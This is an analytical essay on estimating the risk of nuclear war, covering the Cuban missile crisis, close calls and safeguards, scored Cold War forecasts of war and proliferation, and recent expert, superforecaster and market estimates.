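During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy put the odds of war with the Soviets at "between one in three and even", according to *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler 2016). Stigler finds it sobering that a leader would choose a confrontation while believing the odds of war were that high, even if the estimate was too pessimistic.

The peaceful ending does not show that Kennedy's estimate was wrong. The crisis had a 67% chance of ending without war if the risk was one in three, and a 99% chance if the risk was 1%, as his adviser McGeorge Bundy thought. Someone who considered the two estimates equally plausible beforehand should still give Kennedy's a 40% probability afterwards.

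The world would be less likely to get through many such crises by luck. The table treats each risk as a risk of nuclear use and shows the chance of getting through several crises without nuclear use. The last column gives the largest number of crises that would still leave at least a 5% chance of no use.

| Risk in each crisis | No use in one crisis | No use in five | No use in ten | Most crises the record allows |
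|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 4 |
| One in three | 67% | 13% | 1.7% | 7 |
| One in ten | 90% | 59% | 35% | 28 |
| One in a hundred | 99% | 95% | 90% | 298 |

The world therefore probably has not had ten crises as dangerous as Kennedy believed Cuba to be, but it could easily have had one or two. If Cuba carried a one-in-three risk of nuclear use and each of the other 22 crises between nuclear-armed states carried a 5% risk, the chance of no use in all 23 would be 22%. That is far too high for the record to rule out risks of this size.

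Kennedy was estimating the risk of war, which might have started with conventional weapons and ended before anyone used nuclear ones. If half of such wars would have turned nuclear, his lower figure implies a one-in-six risk of nuclear use, and the record would be consistent with up to 16 such crises.

Multiplying the risks also assumes that the outcome of one crisis does not affect the next. Nye (2022) points out in *Is Nuclear War Inevitable?* that the likelihood of nuclear war involves interdependent probabilities as well as independent ones. After the Cuban crisis, the American and Soviet governments set up a direct communications link, which may have made later crises safer. If the risk of use starts at one in three and halves with each crisis, the chance of getting through ten crises without use is 47%, compared with 1.7% if the risk stays at one in three. The record is therefore quite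 consistent with a few very dangerous years followed by much safer ones.

The roulette claim is harder to believe the more luck it requires. Non-use since 1945 is unremarkable if the risk averaged 1% a year, but at 5% it had only a one-in-sixty chance of happening, which is a reason to doubt that the average was so high. Someone who says we have been extraordinarily lucky needs strong evidence from the crises themselves, because the record of non-use is evidence against that view.

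### Did the safeguards work?

Tertrais (2017) argues in *"On The Brink"—Really?* that the famous close calls were not so close. He thinks prudent leaders and effective safeguards explain why none of them led to nuclear use, so they are better evidence that the system works than that the world got lucky. For example, when an officer recognises a false alarm as false, the system's human check has worked as intended.

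Weiner (2023) objects that those who credit deterrence with the absence of war only assume that it was the cause. They take for granted that leaders practised it skilfully enough, but the accidents that didn't lead to war may have ended well by coincidence. The research institute Chatham House adds that individuals have several times averted disaster by disobeying protocol or political guidance. If so, formal safeguards don't explain why those incidents ended safely.

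Tertrais can reply that human judgement is a safeguard, whatever the rules require. That is a good reply if most people in the same position would also have held back. But on 27 October 1962 the officers who shot down the U-2 also used their own judgement, and they made war more likely. If Orlov's account is right, two experienced officers on B-59 judged the same situation differently.

When a close call ends well, the failure of the early safeguards is evidence of danger, and the success of the last one is evidence of safety. Suppose that a crisis gets past the early safeguards 1% of the time in a sound system and 20% of the time in a shaky one, and that the last safeguard then works 90% of the time in both. A close call is 20 times as likely in the shaky system, so seeing one should make us more worried, even though it ended without nuclear use. A crisis that never gets past the early safeguards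 is slightly more likely in the sound system. One close call and 22 uneventful crises would favour the sound system by about five to one, but two close calls and 21 uneventful crises would favour the shaky system by more than four to one.

So a single incident can change the conclusion, and nobody has a complete list of close calls. Bennett notes that secrecy makes the known ones a biased sample, and that the true number is presumably higher. More close calls would suggest weaker early safeguards, but they would also give Tertrais more cases in which the last safeguard held. If it had held only once, it might still fail half the time, but that failure rate would be almost impossible to believe if it had held twenty times in a row.

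Hatfield mentions a 1961 accident in which one small switch kept an American atomic bomb from detonating over North Carolina. An explosion there would not have counted as nuclear use, but the case shows why people disagree about safeguards. Tertrais could say that the switch worked, but an engineer would also want to know why preventing the explosion depended on a single switch.

OUPblog's *Nuclear risk analysis will not save us* summarises an article by Pelopidas and Kjølv Egeland. They don't object to particular safety measures, but they think a programme of reducing nuclear risk falsely promises a lasting solution. The existence of luck alone doesn't establish this, because making false alarms rarer would leave fewer occasions on which anyone needs to be lucky, though there would still be some.

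### Near misses that look like successes

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied how people judge disasters that almost happen. In one experiment, participants evaluated the manager of an unmanned space mission. Everyone read about the same decisions, but the mission succeeded in one version, failed in another and escaped failure only by luck in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one, and better than the one whose mission failed.

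In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a possible storm. Those who learned that the rover had come through similar conditions unharmed were more willing to drive on, although everyone had the same information about the chance of damage. When the chance is already known, a lucky escape is no reason to lower it. But nobody knows the chance of nuclear use, so it is reasonable to learn something from past crises that ended well, though it is a mistake to count a narrow escape as an ordinary success.

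Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that people take more risks after a near miss if they think of it as a disaster that did not happen, and fewer if they think of it as one that almost did. This finding is directly relevant to how historians describe the events of 1962. Kalanyos likewise proposes that leaders who believe they have been lucky may become less confident and more willing to cooperate.

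Overconfidence is common among such leaders' advisers. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that they were overwhelmingly overconfident, though two minutes of training improved their judgements significantly. Their errors were especially likely to be false positives, so overconfident officials do not always underestimate danger. Kennedy, for example, may have been too sure that war was likely.

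The American space shuttle shows what can happen when an organisation learns the wrong lesson from near misses. Shuttles had completed 24 missions when, on 28 January 1986, a rubber seal in one of *Challenger*'s booster rockets failed and the shuttle broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight had ranged from about 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

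Twenty-four successes could not settle this disagreement. They had a 79% chance at the engineers' rate and a nearly 100% chance at the managers'. Even at a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, there was an 8% chance of 24 successes. Two shuttles were eventually lost in 135 flights, a rate of about 1 in 70.

NASA also had evidence of danger that did not show up in its count of 24 successful flights. After some of those flights, engineers found that hot gas had eroded the seals. In one case it had burned a third of the way to the depth at which a seal would fail, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so the damage was a sign that something was wrong even though the flights had succeeded.

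## How did Cold War predictions of nuclear war and proliferation turn out?

Most people who made predictions about nuclear weapons during the Cold War predicted a nuclear war that never came, and they expected nuclear proliferation, the spread of the weapons to new states, to happen much faster than it did. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reviewed six decades of American intelligence estimates and expert writing and found them far too pessimistic overall, though the forecasts also missed some important developments. Judging such forecasts fairly requires checking each one against its own wording and deadline.

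### Forecasts of war

C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a scientist, made the best-known prediction in 1960. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, he told an American audience that they had to choose between a risk and a certainty. The risk was an agreement to restrict nuclear arms, starting with a ban on tests. Without one, he said, the arms race would certainly accelerate and other countries would join in. China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years at most, and some of those bombs would go off within ten.

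Snow thought this followed from statistics, because if enough states made enough weapons, some would explode through "accident, or folly, or madness". An accidental nuclear explosion would have proved him right, although it would not count as nuclear use. Neither had happened by 1970, and neither has since.

The arms race continued after the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They kept testing underground, and the world had more than twice as many warheads in 1986 as in 1962. The agreement is therefore weak grounds for saying that Snow's forecast never applied. His statistical argument should have applied to the extra weapons regardless of any treaty. The argument is weak because he gave no estimate of how likely any one weapon is to go off, so "enough" weapons could mean ten thousand or ten billion.

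At about the same time, the American strategist Herman Kahn warned that unless people thought more seriously about strategy, the world would not reach 2000, and perhaps not even 1965, without a cataclysm. *Atomic Obsession* (Mueller, 2010) lists this among many failed alarms. But Kahn could reply that people did think more seriously, partly because of him, and nobody could disprove it.

Mueller quotes a scientist who made a much clearer prediction in 1974, that a nuclear explosion would "kill a lot of people" once every four or five years. If such explosions happened once every five years on average, the chance of none in the 52 years since would be about one in 33,000.

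Other famous predictions had no deadline. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war. John McCone, the CIA's director in the early 1960s, thought that if China got the bomb, nuclear war would be "almost inevitable" unless the Western alliance grew much stronger. A defender of either prediction can always say that the war is still coming. The diplomat Joseph Grew wrote in 1945 that a war with the Soviet Union was as certain as anything in the world, and his forecast was proved wrong when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 without such a war.

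A few people made calmer predictions. The American scholar Michael Mandelbaum predicted in 1983 that the nuclear future would be like the past and that the superpowers would continue to deter each other. He was right about that, but he wrongly expected their arms race to last into the twenty-first century.

### Forecasts of new nuclear states

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as twenty-five. (Yusuf describes these as new nuclear states, but Kennedy's words refer to the total.) In 1975 there were six, or seven with Israel, which has never confirmed its weapons but probably had them by the late 1960s.

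Kennedy had made an earlier forecast during the 1960 election campaign, when he said that ten, fifteen or twenty countries might have a nuclear capacity by 1964, but only five did.

A month before the 1963 warning, Robert McNamara told Kennedy in a secret memorandum that at least eight more countries might get nuclear weapons within a decade. He named China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. China and Israel got them within the decade, India a year after it ended, and South Africa later. McNamara also rated countries' motivation to get the bomb as high for China, moderate to high for Israel and Egypt, moderate for West Germany, and low or unclear for the others. A forecast that only the three most motivated countries would get weapons within the decade would have been wrong only about Egypt.

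Yusuf blames the early overestimates partly on this confusion between being able to build a bomb and wanting one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to build a bomb had yet resisted doing so. He was extrapolating from only four countries, and Canada may already have been an exception. The British writers Leonard Beaton and John Maddox estimated in 1962 that it had been able to build a bomb since 1957.

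Beaton and Maddox paid more attention to what governments wanted, and their predictions were more accurate. They assessed ten countries and judged the mood in eight to be against getting nuclear weapons. Six of those eight never built any; the exceptions were India and Israel. But after China's first test in 1964, Beaton changed his mind. In 1966 he suggested that eight more states might get nuclear weapons between 1975 and 1985, and that there might be 32 nuclear states by 1995. Only two of the eight, Pakistan and South Africa, ever built them.

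American intelligence analysts reacted to the Chinese test more sensibly, at least at first. In 1966 they judged that only India could cross the nuclear threshold in the next several years, and that Pakistan, South Africa and Egypt were further away and would need outside help. Three of the four eventually built nuclear weapons. Yusuf considers the judgement about India correct, which is fair if we count only open tests, but Israel probably crossed the threshold sooner. In 1975, after India's first test, the CIA named ten more countries with the potential and incentives to build a nuclear explosive. Only Pakistan and South Africa did, and the list left out North Korea.

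### Developments that came sooner than expected

In 1948 American intelligence put the most probable date of the first Soviet atomic test at mid-1953. The CIA repeated that date in a report it circulated five days before the Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949.

American analysts also had trouble predicting China's nuclear progress. In 1957 they thought it might not start a weapons programme for more than a decade, and they expected slow progress after that. By 1960 they knew of Soviet help and thought China could test a device between 1962 and 1964, which was right. But in 1962 they decided that technical problems and a slowdown in Soviet aid could delay the test by several years beyond 1963. They also expected China to use plutonium, but the bomb it tested in 1964 used highly enriched uranium, which the CIA had not expected to be ready before 1966.

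India tested its first device in 1974, later than American intelligence had projected. Yusuf writes that virtually no one expected India to declare itself a nuclear-armed state in 1998.

Mueller's own record is mixed. In 1967 he suggested that the spread of nuclear weapons might already have "approached a finite solution". That was much more accurate than Kennedy's warning, but India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa all built nuclear weapons afterwards.

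### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score measures how far a forecast probability was from what happened. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

The table scores twelve predictions as if their makers had been certain. The ranges in the outcome column depend on whether Israel counts.

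| Prediction | Deadline | Outcome | Brier score if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, 1949: first Soviet test in mid-1953 | 1953 | Test in August 1949 | 1 |
| US intelligence, 1958: 16 nuclear states | 1968 | 5 or 6 | 1 |
| US intelligence, 1960: Chinese test between 1962 and 1964 | 1964 | Test in 1964 | 0 |
| Snow, 1960: some bombs go off unless states agree on tests | 1970 | None went off; partial agreement in 1963 | 1, or void |
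| Kahn, about 1960: cataclysm unless people think harder about strategy | 2000 | No cataclysm | 1, or void |
| Kennedy, 1960: at least 10 nuclear states | 1964 | 5 | 1 |
| McNamara, 1963: at least 8 new nuclear states | 1973 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Kennedy, 1963: 10 nuclear states | 1970 | 5 or 6 | 1 |
| Kennedy, 1963: at least 15 nuclear states | 1975 | 6 or 7 | 1 |
| US intelligence, 1966: India alone crosses the threshold | "Next several years" | India tested in 1974 | 0, or 1 if Israel counts |
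| Beaton, 1966: 32 nuclear states | 1995 | 8 at most | 1 |
| Kahn, 1970: Japan starts acquiring nuclear weapons | 1980 | It did not | 1 |

This scoring is harsh, because most of these people were describing what might happen. If Kennedy thought there was a 30% chance of fifteen nuclear states by 1975, he scores only 0.09, which is respectable. He gave no probability, so we cannot tell whether he was badly wrong or just worried about something unlikely.

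McNamara's list can be tested more finely because it contains eight separate forecasts. Someone certain that all eight countries would have nuclear weapons by 1973 would have been wrong about six, for an average score of 0.75. Someone certain that none would get them would have scored 0.25. Someone who gave each country a 25% chance would have scored 0.19, the best of the three, without knowing which countries would succeed.

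Snow claimed to be certain, so if his forecast counts at all, it gets the worst possible score. He would also have counted an accidental explosion, but there were none. The next table compares certainty with several constant yearly probabilities of nuclear use over ten years.

| Forecast yearly probability of use | Implied chance of use in ten years | Score after ten years without use | Score if use had happened |
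|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.009 | 0.82 |
| 3% | 26% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 65% | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Certain within ten years | 100% | 1 | 0 |

After a decade without nuclear use, the lowest forecast scores best even if it was too low, so someone who had called nuclear war impossible would have outscored everyone else. If the true rate was 3% a year, there was still a 74% chance that the decade would pass without use, in which case a forecaster who said 1% would outscore one who correctly said 3%. Ten years without use are only about 1.2 times as likely at 1% a year as at 3%.

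Snow's failed prediction therefore strongly suggests that he was wrong to be certain, but it is very weak evidence that the risk was low, because someone who believed in 1960 that the risk was 3% a year would also have expected his prediction to fail.

We can learn more from the proliferation forecasts, because they involve many countries that could have built the bomb and did not. But the forecasts are not independent. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts and policy makers shared a "proliferation paradigm", a way of seeing the nuclear past and future that limited the policies they could imagine. If Kennedy, McNamara and Beaton all made the same assumption about how technology spreads, their failed forecasts are closer to one mistake than to several.

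### Did the warnings prevent what they predicted?

A warning can prove false because people act on it. Kennedy qualified his 1963 forecast with the words "unless we are successful", and governments did try to prevent proliferation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, commits members without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. Sweden gave up its weapons programme in the 1960s, and South Korea did the same in the 1970s under American pressure.

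China's 1964 nuclear test raised fears that other states would follow. Only India built an arsenal in response, but in *Nuclear Dominoes* the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that this was largely because the United States saw the danger and worked to stop it. If he is right, the people who predicted a chain reaction understood the pressures well and were wrong about the outcome partly because Washington listened to them.

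We can test this by comparing countries that depended on the United States with countries that did not. *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (Miller 2014) finds that dependent states became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after the United States adopted sanctions policies in the late 1970s. Miller credits the threat of sanctions with most of the decline in proliferation over time. The sanctions that the United States actually imposed mostly failed. *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT* (Miller 2015) argues that this is because the threat had already deterred the states that sanctions could influence, so only those determined to continue were left to sanction. That is plausible, but it means that the theory can explain both states that give in and states that defy sanctions, so neither counts against it.

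Such statistics also depend on judgements about when each weapons programme began and ended. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, warn that these dates are ambiguous and that researchers rarely check whether other reasonable dates would change their results. Because there have been so few programmes, redating one or two could affect the findings.

The sanctions policies cannot explain why the most famous forecasts failed, because the deadlines that Kennedy and McNamara set had all passed by the end of 1975, before those policies existed. Earlier American efforts, including promises to defend allies, may have helped limit proliferation. But those promises were older than the warnings, so forecasters who expected a rush of new nuclear states in Europe had underrated the promises' effect. American intelligence analysts had already written in 1960 that European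 allies would resist building their own bombs as long as they could trust American protection.

Miller also argues that American policy became stricter after 1964. Fuhrmann, who reviewed Miller's book in a roundtable published by ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, accepts that the Chinese test caused serious alarm. But he doubts that it was a sharp break, because some officials had been worried before.

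The treaty's effect is hard to separate from other influences on proliferation. An Iranian withdrawal would be only the second in the treaty's history, according to an essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, but states that never wanted the bomb would have stayed in anyway. Wikiversity's *Forecasting nuclear proliferation* examines the intervals between countries' first tests and finds no sign that the treaty had any effect. By its dates, which put Israel's first test in 1979, four countries followed the United States in the 25 years before the treaty and four more in the 56 years since. The apparent slowdown could be due to chance, because even at a constant rate there is about a one-in-five probability that at least four of the eight first tests would fall in those initial 25 years.

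Warnings can also make the predicted outcome more likely. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation fears that calling a chain reaction unavoidable gives countries an excuse to join it. Mueller describes how alarm about the Chinese bomb led officials in Washington to consider bombing China's nuclear facilities, perhaps together with the Soviet Union. If they had done so, McCone's forecast of nuclear war might have helped cause one.

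The claim that warnings prevented nuclear war is almost impossible to test, because there was no second Cold War without warnings to compare with the first. Mueller observes that the arms control agreements of the 1960s improved relations but did not reduce either side's nuclear capacity. Whether this supports the claim depends on whether the danger came from the weapons or from the hostility between the two sides.

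Some overestimates cannot be explained by warnings that led people to prevent the predicted outcome. In 1957 American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had four. The estimate was secret, so it is very unlikely to have persuaded the Soviets to build fewer missiles. This mistake suggests that analysts sometimes leaned towards the worst case even when no warning could have changed the result.

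### Were they really forecasts?

Some of these predictions were meant to persuade. Snow wanted scientists to support a test ban, and he argued that nobody sane would hesitate between a risk and a certainty. That argument would have been much weaker if he had put the chance of disaster at 20%. But he also said he was speaking as responsibly as he could, so it is fair to take his prediction literally.

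Rhetoric explains only part of the error in the public predictions, because McNamara's secret total was also far too high, even though it wasn't meant to sway the public. Yusuf finds that intelligence estimates before 1964 were somewhat less pessimistic than the work of independent experts, and he finds no sign that analysts adjusted them to suit government policy.

Another warning sign is a shifting deadline. Kennedy moved his from 1964 to the 1970s without explaining why the first forecast had failed. Michael Krepon was more candid in *Predicting Proliferation* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), where he admitted that he had sometimes joined in predicting that other countries would follow Iran and North Korea, although proliferation had been limited and slow.

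### Do we remember only the failures?

People are more likely to quote a prediction of doom than a prediction that nothing much will happen. Mueller wants to calm his readers, so his collection contains many alarming predictions that did not come true. It also contains some sober forecasts that are much less famous. In the early 1960s Robert Johnson, a State Department official, correctly predicted that a nuclear-armed China would avoid rash military action and would not use its bombs for blackmail. Kennedy thought that China would dominate South East Asia as soon as it had them.

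One way to correct for this selection is to use routine forecasts, whether or not they were memorable. For proliferation, Yusuf's intelligence estimates are the closest to such a sample. They include good forecasts, such as those of 1960 on China and 1966 on India, but they still tend to overestimate the number of nuclear states. The bias was therefore real, though smaller than famous quotations suggest. Even a complete collection of expert forecasts might not be balanced because, as the political scientist Richard Betts remarked, the people interested in proliferation were those inclined to worry about it.

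There is no comparable series of official forecasts of nuclear war. Opinion polls avoid the problem of famous quotations, and after 1945 they found that large shares of Americans expected another world war within 25 years. But even the polls overrepresent frightening times, because pollsters asked the question regularly until 1963 and then largely stopped as fear of war subsided.

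## Is the risk now the same as the average since 1945?

Estimates based on 81 years of non-use assume that the coming years will resemble those years. Even if the arithmetic is correct, the next decade could be much safer or much more dangerous than an average decade since 1945. The arsenals, the states that own them and the treaties between those states have all changed, with some changes raising the risk and others lowering it.

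### Reasons to think the risk has fallen

The world has fewer than a fifth as many nuclear warheads as it had in 1986. The reduction limits how many people a nuclear war could kill, but it does much less to lower the chance of one, since a state needs only one warhead to end the record of non-use.

The United States and Russia have also given up some risky practices. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear policy specialist at the think tank New America, discussed several of them in a 2022 critique of a forecast by a team called Samotsvety. In 1994 the American and Russian presidents pledged to set their long-range missiles so that one launched by accident would land in the ocean. The United States stopped keeping its bombers on airborne alert, and in 2010 it decided to put only one warhead on each land-based missile. Single-warhead missiles are less attractive targets, so a president has less reason to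 fire them before an enemy can destroy them.

Scoblic thinks most of these changes reduce the risk less than they appear to. Crews can retarget missiles in seconds, bombers can return to alert in minutes, and Russia did not limit its own missiles to one warhead each. The measures probably do more to prevent accidents in calm periods than to prevent war in a crisis, when governments would be most tempted to reverse them.

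The end of the Cold War removed the most obvious route to nuclear war, a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Lundgren, who published in 2013, assumed that the danger of a large conventional war turning nuclear fell to zero afterwards. That is harder to believe now that Russia has seized Crimea, in 2014, and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, in 2022.

### Reasons to think the risk has risen

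More rivals now have nuclear weapons. For most of the Cold War, India and Pakistan could not have fought a nuclear war with each other, and neither could the United States and North Korea. China kept a small force for decades but now has about 620 warheads and is adding more, so the United States has to plan for two large opponents at once.

New START, a treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired in February 2026. No treaty now limits the world's two largest arsenals. Agreements on missile defences, intermediate-range missiles and observation flights had already collapsed. Scoblic argues that such agreements helped each side see and predict the other's behaviour. Without them, it is easier to mistake routine preparations for signs of an attack, though losing them gives nobody a new reason to attack. President Trump's plan to resume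 nuclear testing adds to the uncertainty.

McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, worries most about leaders. In many of the newer nuclear states, and many of those seeking the bomb, institutions and public opinion barely restrain the ruler. Such rulers choose advisers for loyalty, so they may never hear that they are wrong. McDermott adds that first-hand memories of Hiroshima are fading, and that these dangers are worse in combination than separately. Her argument is a good reason not to assume that deterrence will always work. It is a weaker reason to think the risk is higher now than in the past, because Stalin and Mao both controlled nuclear weapons and few people dared to contradict either of them.

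Leaders may also have less time to think. In Lundgren's model, the Cuban missile crisis had a 14% chance of causing a nuclear war. A similar crisis after the mid-1970s would have had a 37% chance, because by then both sides were under pressure to launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack instead of waiting for the first explosion. These figures depend on Lundgren's judgements about how often people mistake false alarms for attacks. But more than 2,000 warheads are still on high alert, so another crisis like Cuba could be more dangerous than the first, even if the years between crises have become safer.

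Artificial intelligence could raise or lower the risk. Software that is better at recognising false alarms would give leaders fewer mistaken reasons to fire, but software that presents a wrong assessment persuasively or speeds up decisions would be dangerous. McDermott is especially concerned about systems with full control over assessing threats and using nuclear weapons. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked nuclear experts about a proposal for the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to develop a shared method for judging the risks of AI in nuclear command systems and agree not to use high-risk models there.

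### How to adjust the record

If the hazard rate is now k times its average since 1945, the next ten years carry as much risk as 10k average years. The general rule for exposure then gives a chance of nuclear use in those ten years of 10k/(81 + 10k). This is about 6% if the hazard rate is half the average (k = 0.5), 11% if it equals the average (k = 1), and 27% if it is three times the average (k = 3).

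If these three values of k are equally plausible, the results should be averaged, which gives almost 15%. The average is higher than 11% because tripling the hazard adds more risk than halving it removes. Being unsure whether the world has become safer or more dangerous therefore doesn't justify using the unadjusted figure.

We can learn little about k from the record itself, because the recent period is so short. Four years passed without nuclear use after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. If the long-run average is 1% a year, the chance of four years without use was 96% with k = 1, 89% with k = 3, and still 66% with k = 10.

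Informed people also disagree about whether k is above or below 1. In 2022 Samotsvety and Scoblic both started from Luisa Rodriguez's estimate of 0.38% a year for a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Samotsvety adjusted it downwards, citing new methods of de-escalation and lessons from close calls. Scoblic pointed out that the team's link for "new" methods led to a page about the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963. He raised the estimate to 0.65% because of the loss of arms control treaties, without yet allowing for the war in Ukraine.

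Scoblic has the stronger argument about whether the risk has risen or fallen since 2010, when the two countries were still signing treaties. It is harder to say whether the risk is now above the average since 1945, because that average includes the crises over Berlin and Cuba. Any value of k from 0.5 to 3 seems defensible.

The risk over the next decade depends heavily on whether it includes a severe crisis. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably carried more than 10% of all the risk in the 66 years after 1955. If so, that month was as dangerous as six or seven average years. A decade at half the average risk has a 6% chance of nuclear use, but adding one such month would raise that chance to more than 12%.

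### What forecasters say now

In the largest survey of nuclear experts, run between March and May 2024, Williams and colleagues asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median answer was 5% among 110 experts, 1% among 41 superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) and 10% in a separate sample of 401 members of the public. At a constant rate, these figures equal about 0.25%, 0.05% and 0.5% a year.

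The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter saying 1% or less and another quarter saying 18.5% or more. They may also be unrepresentative. Of the 514 specialists the researchers emailed, those who worry about nuclear war may have been more willing to spend hours on the questions. Few participants came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

Respondents who gave low probabilities often cited the absence of nuclear use since 1945, along with deterrence and better safety mechanisms. Their forecasts are therefore partly based on that record and are not independent evidence of what it implies. Respondents who gave high probabilities cited current conflicts, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and weaker arms control.

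Survey respondents also estimated how particular events before 2030 would change their forecast of a catastrophe by 2045. The table shows the median answers. Except for the invasion of Taiwan, a "conflict" is one that causes more than 500 deaths in a calendar year.

| Event before 2030 | Chance, experts | Catastrophe forecast multiplied by | Chance, superforecasters | Catastrophe forecast multiplied by |
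|---|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |
| Conflict between India and Pakistan | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1 |
| Conflict between Russia and a NATO member other than the United States | 10% | 3 | 5.5% | 1.9 |
| Conflict between Russia and the United States | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |

These answers suggest that much of the risk lies in a few possible futures. Taken at face value, the experts' figures for Taiwan mean that more than half of their forecast comes from futures in which China invades by 2030. If China has not invaded by then, they should lower the forecast by about two fifths. An invasion would also be a sign that relations had already deteriorated, so the multipliers do not show that it would cause all of the extra danger.

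Surprisingly, the median respondent would not change their forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect, although deterrence theory depends on weapons that can survive a first strike. An accidental detonation would not change the median forecast either, and about 15% of participants would lower theirs because the shock might lead governments to take more precautions.

The experts' answers about smaller events also fit poorly with their main forecast. Their median estimates of the chance before 2030 were 1% for a deliberate nuclear attack and 1.3% for one launched in response to a false alarm. Together these amount to about 0.4% a year, or 8% by 2045 if the rate stays constant. For the chance of a catastrophe to be 5%, about six in ten such attacks would have to lead to 10 million deaths. But the median expert said a deliberate attack would only quadruple the forecast, from 5% to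 20%. Medians from different questions need not describe any one person's beliefs, and some experts may expect more danger after 2030. Even so, the 5% figure may be too high, or the estimates for smaller events too low.

### Crowds and markets

Online forecasts address nuclear use more directly. *Will a nuclear weapon be detonated as an act of war* (tetraspace, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, covers the period to 2050. In November 2025, 501 forecasters together put the probability at 25%, or about 1.2% a year. That is close to the 23% that the time-invariant rule would have given for the same period. When 441 people had answered, the median was 20% and the mean was 28.8%, so a minority of very high forecasts can noticeably affect the result.

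Forecasts for a single year are less reliable. Manifold's *Nuclear weapon used offensively in 2026*, a small play-money market, stood at 5% in April 2026 and 2% in May. That drop probably reflects a few bets more than any change in the world. Polymarket, where people bet real money, opened a market on a nuclear detonation in 2026 but removed it within hours. By then it had attracted close to a million dollars in trading, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*.

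The wording of these forecasting questions matters as much as the probability forecasters give. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2027, will a nuclear device be detonated* (2025) counts tests and accidents as well as attacks. If a government resumed nuclear testing, the answer would be yes even if nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war.

Americans seem to have become more worried about nuclear war. In polls that Williams and colleagues cite, the share of American adults who thought a nuclear war fairly or very likely within ten years rose from 34% in February 2022 to 67% in February 2024. Different organisations ran the two polls, so some of the rise may be due to differences in who answered.

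### Records, causes and judgement

Older estimates combine the non-use record with a model of what might cause a war, in varying proportions. Hellman uses the record to set an upper limit and the frequency of crises to set a lower one. He thinks 10% a year is too high because 66 years passed after 1955 without nuclear use. He thinks 0.1% is too low because the world could then expect to go about a thousand years before a nuclear war. If a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis happened every 66 years, there would be about fifteen in that time, and he doubts that all of them would end peacefully. He therefore estimates the risk at 1% a year, to the nearest power of ten.

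Hellman's method gives a sound upper limit, but its lower limit depends on how likely a crisis like Cuba is to lead to nuclear war. One such crisis every 66 years produces a risk of 0.1% a year only if about one in fifteen leads to nuclear war. If McGeorge Bundy was right to put the risk in 1962 at 1%, the same calculation gives 0.015% a year.

Lundgren estimates the risk from the possible causes of nuclear war, then adjusts for the fact that none occurred. When he halves or doubles ten of his assumptions, the risk for the whole Cold War ranges from 16% to 95%. Scoblic also divides the problem into steps. In March 2022 he gave a 5% chance that Russia and NATO would fight a conventional war within a year, and a 25% chance that such a war would turn nuclear. Multiplying the two gives a 1.25% chance of nuclear war starting this way.

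The table converts the main estimates to yearly rates, assuming that each rate is constant.

| Estimate | Event | Yearly rate | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lundgren, 2013 | Nuclear war during the Cold War | 2.1% | Causes, updated on non-use |
| Hellman | Major nuclear war | About 1% | Non-use and the frequency of crises |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | Russia–NATO exchange that kills at least one person | 0.8% | An earlier estimate, adjusted |
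| Scoblic, 2022 | The same | 1.25% | Causes |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024, experts | More than 10 million deaths | 0.25% | Judgement |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% | Judgement |
| tetraspace's question, 2025 | Any use in war | 1.2% | Judgement |

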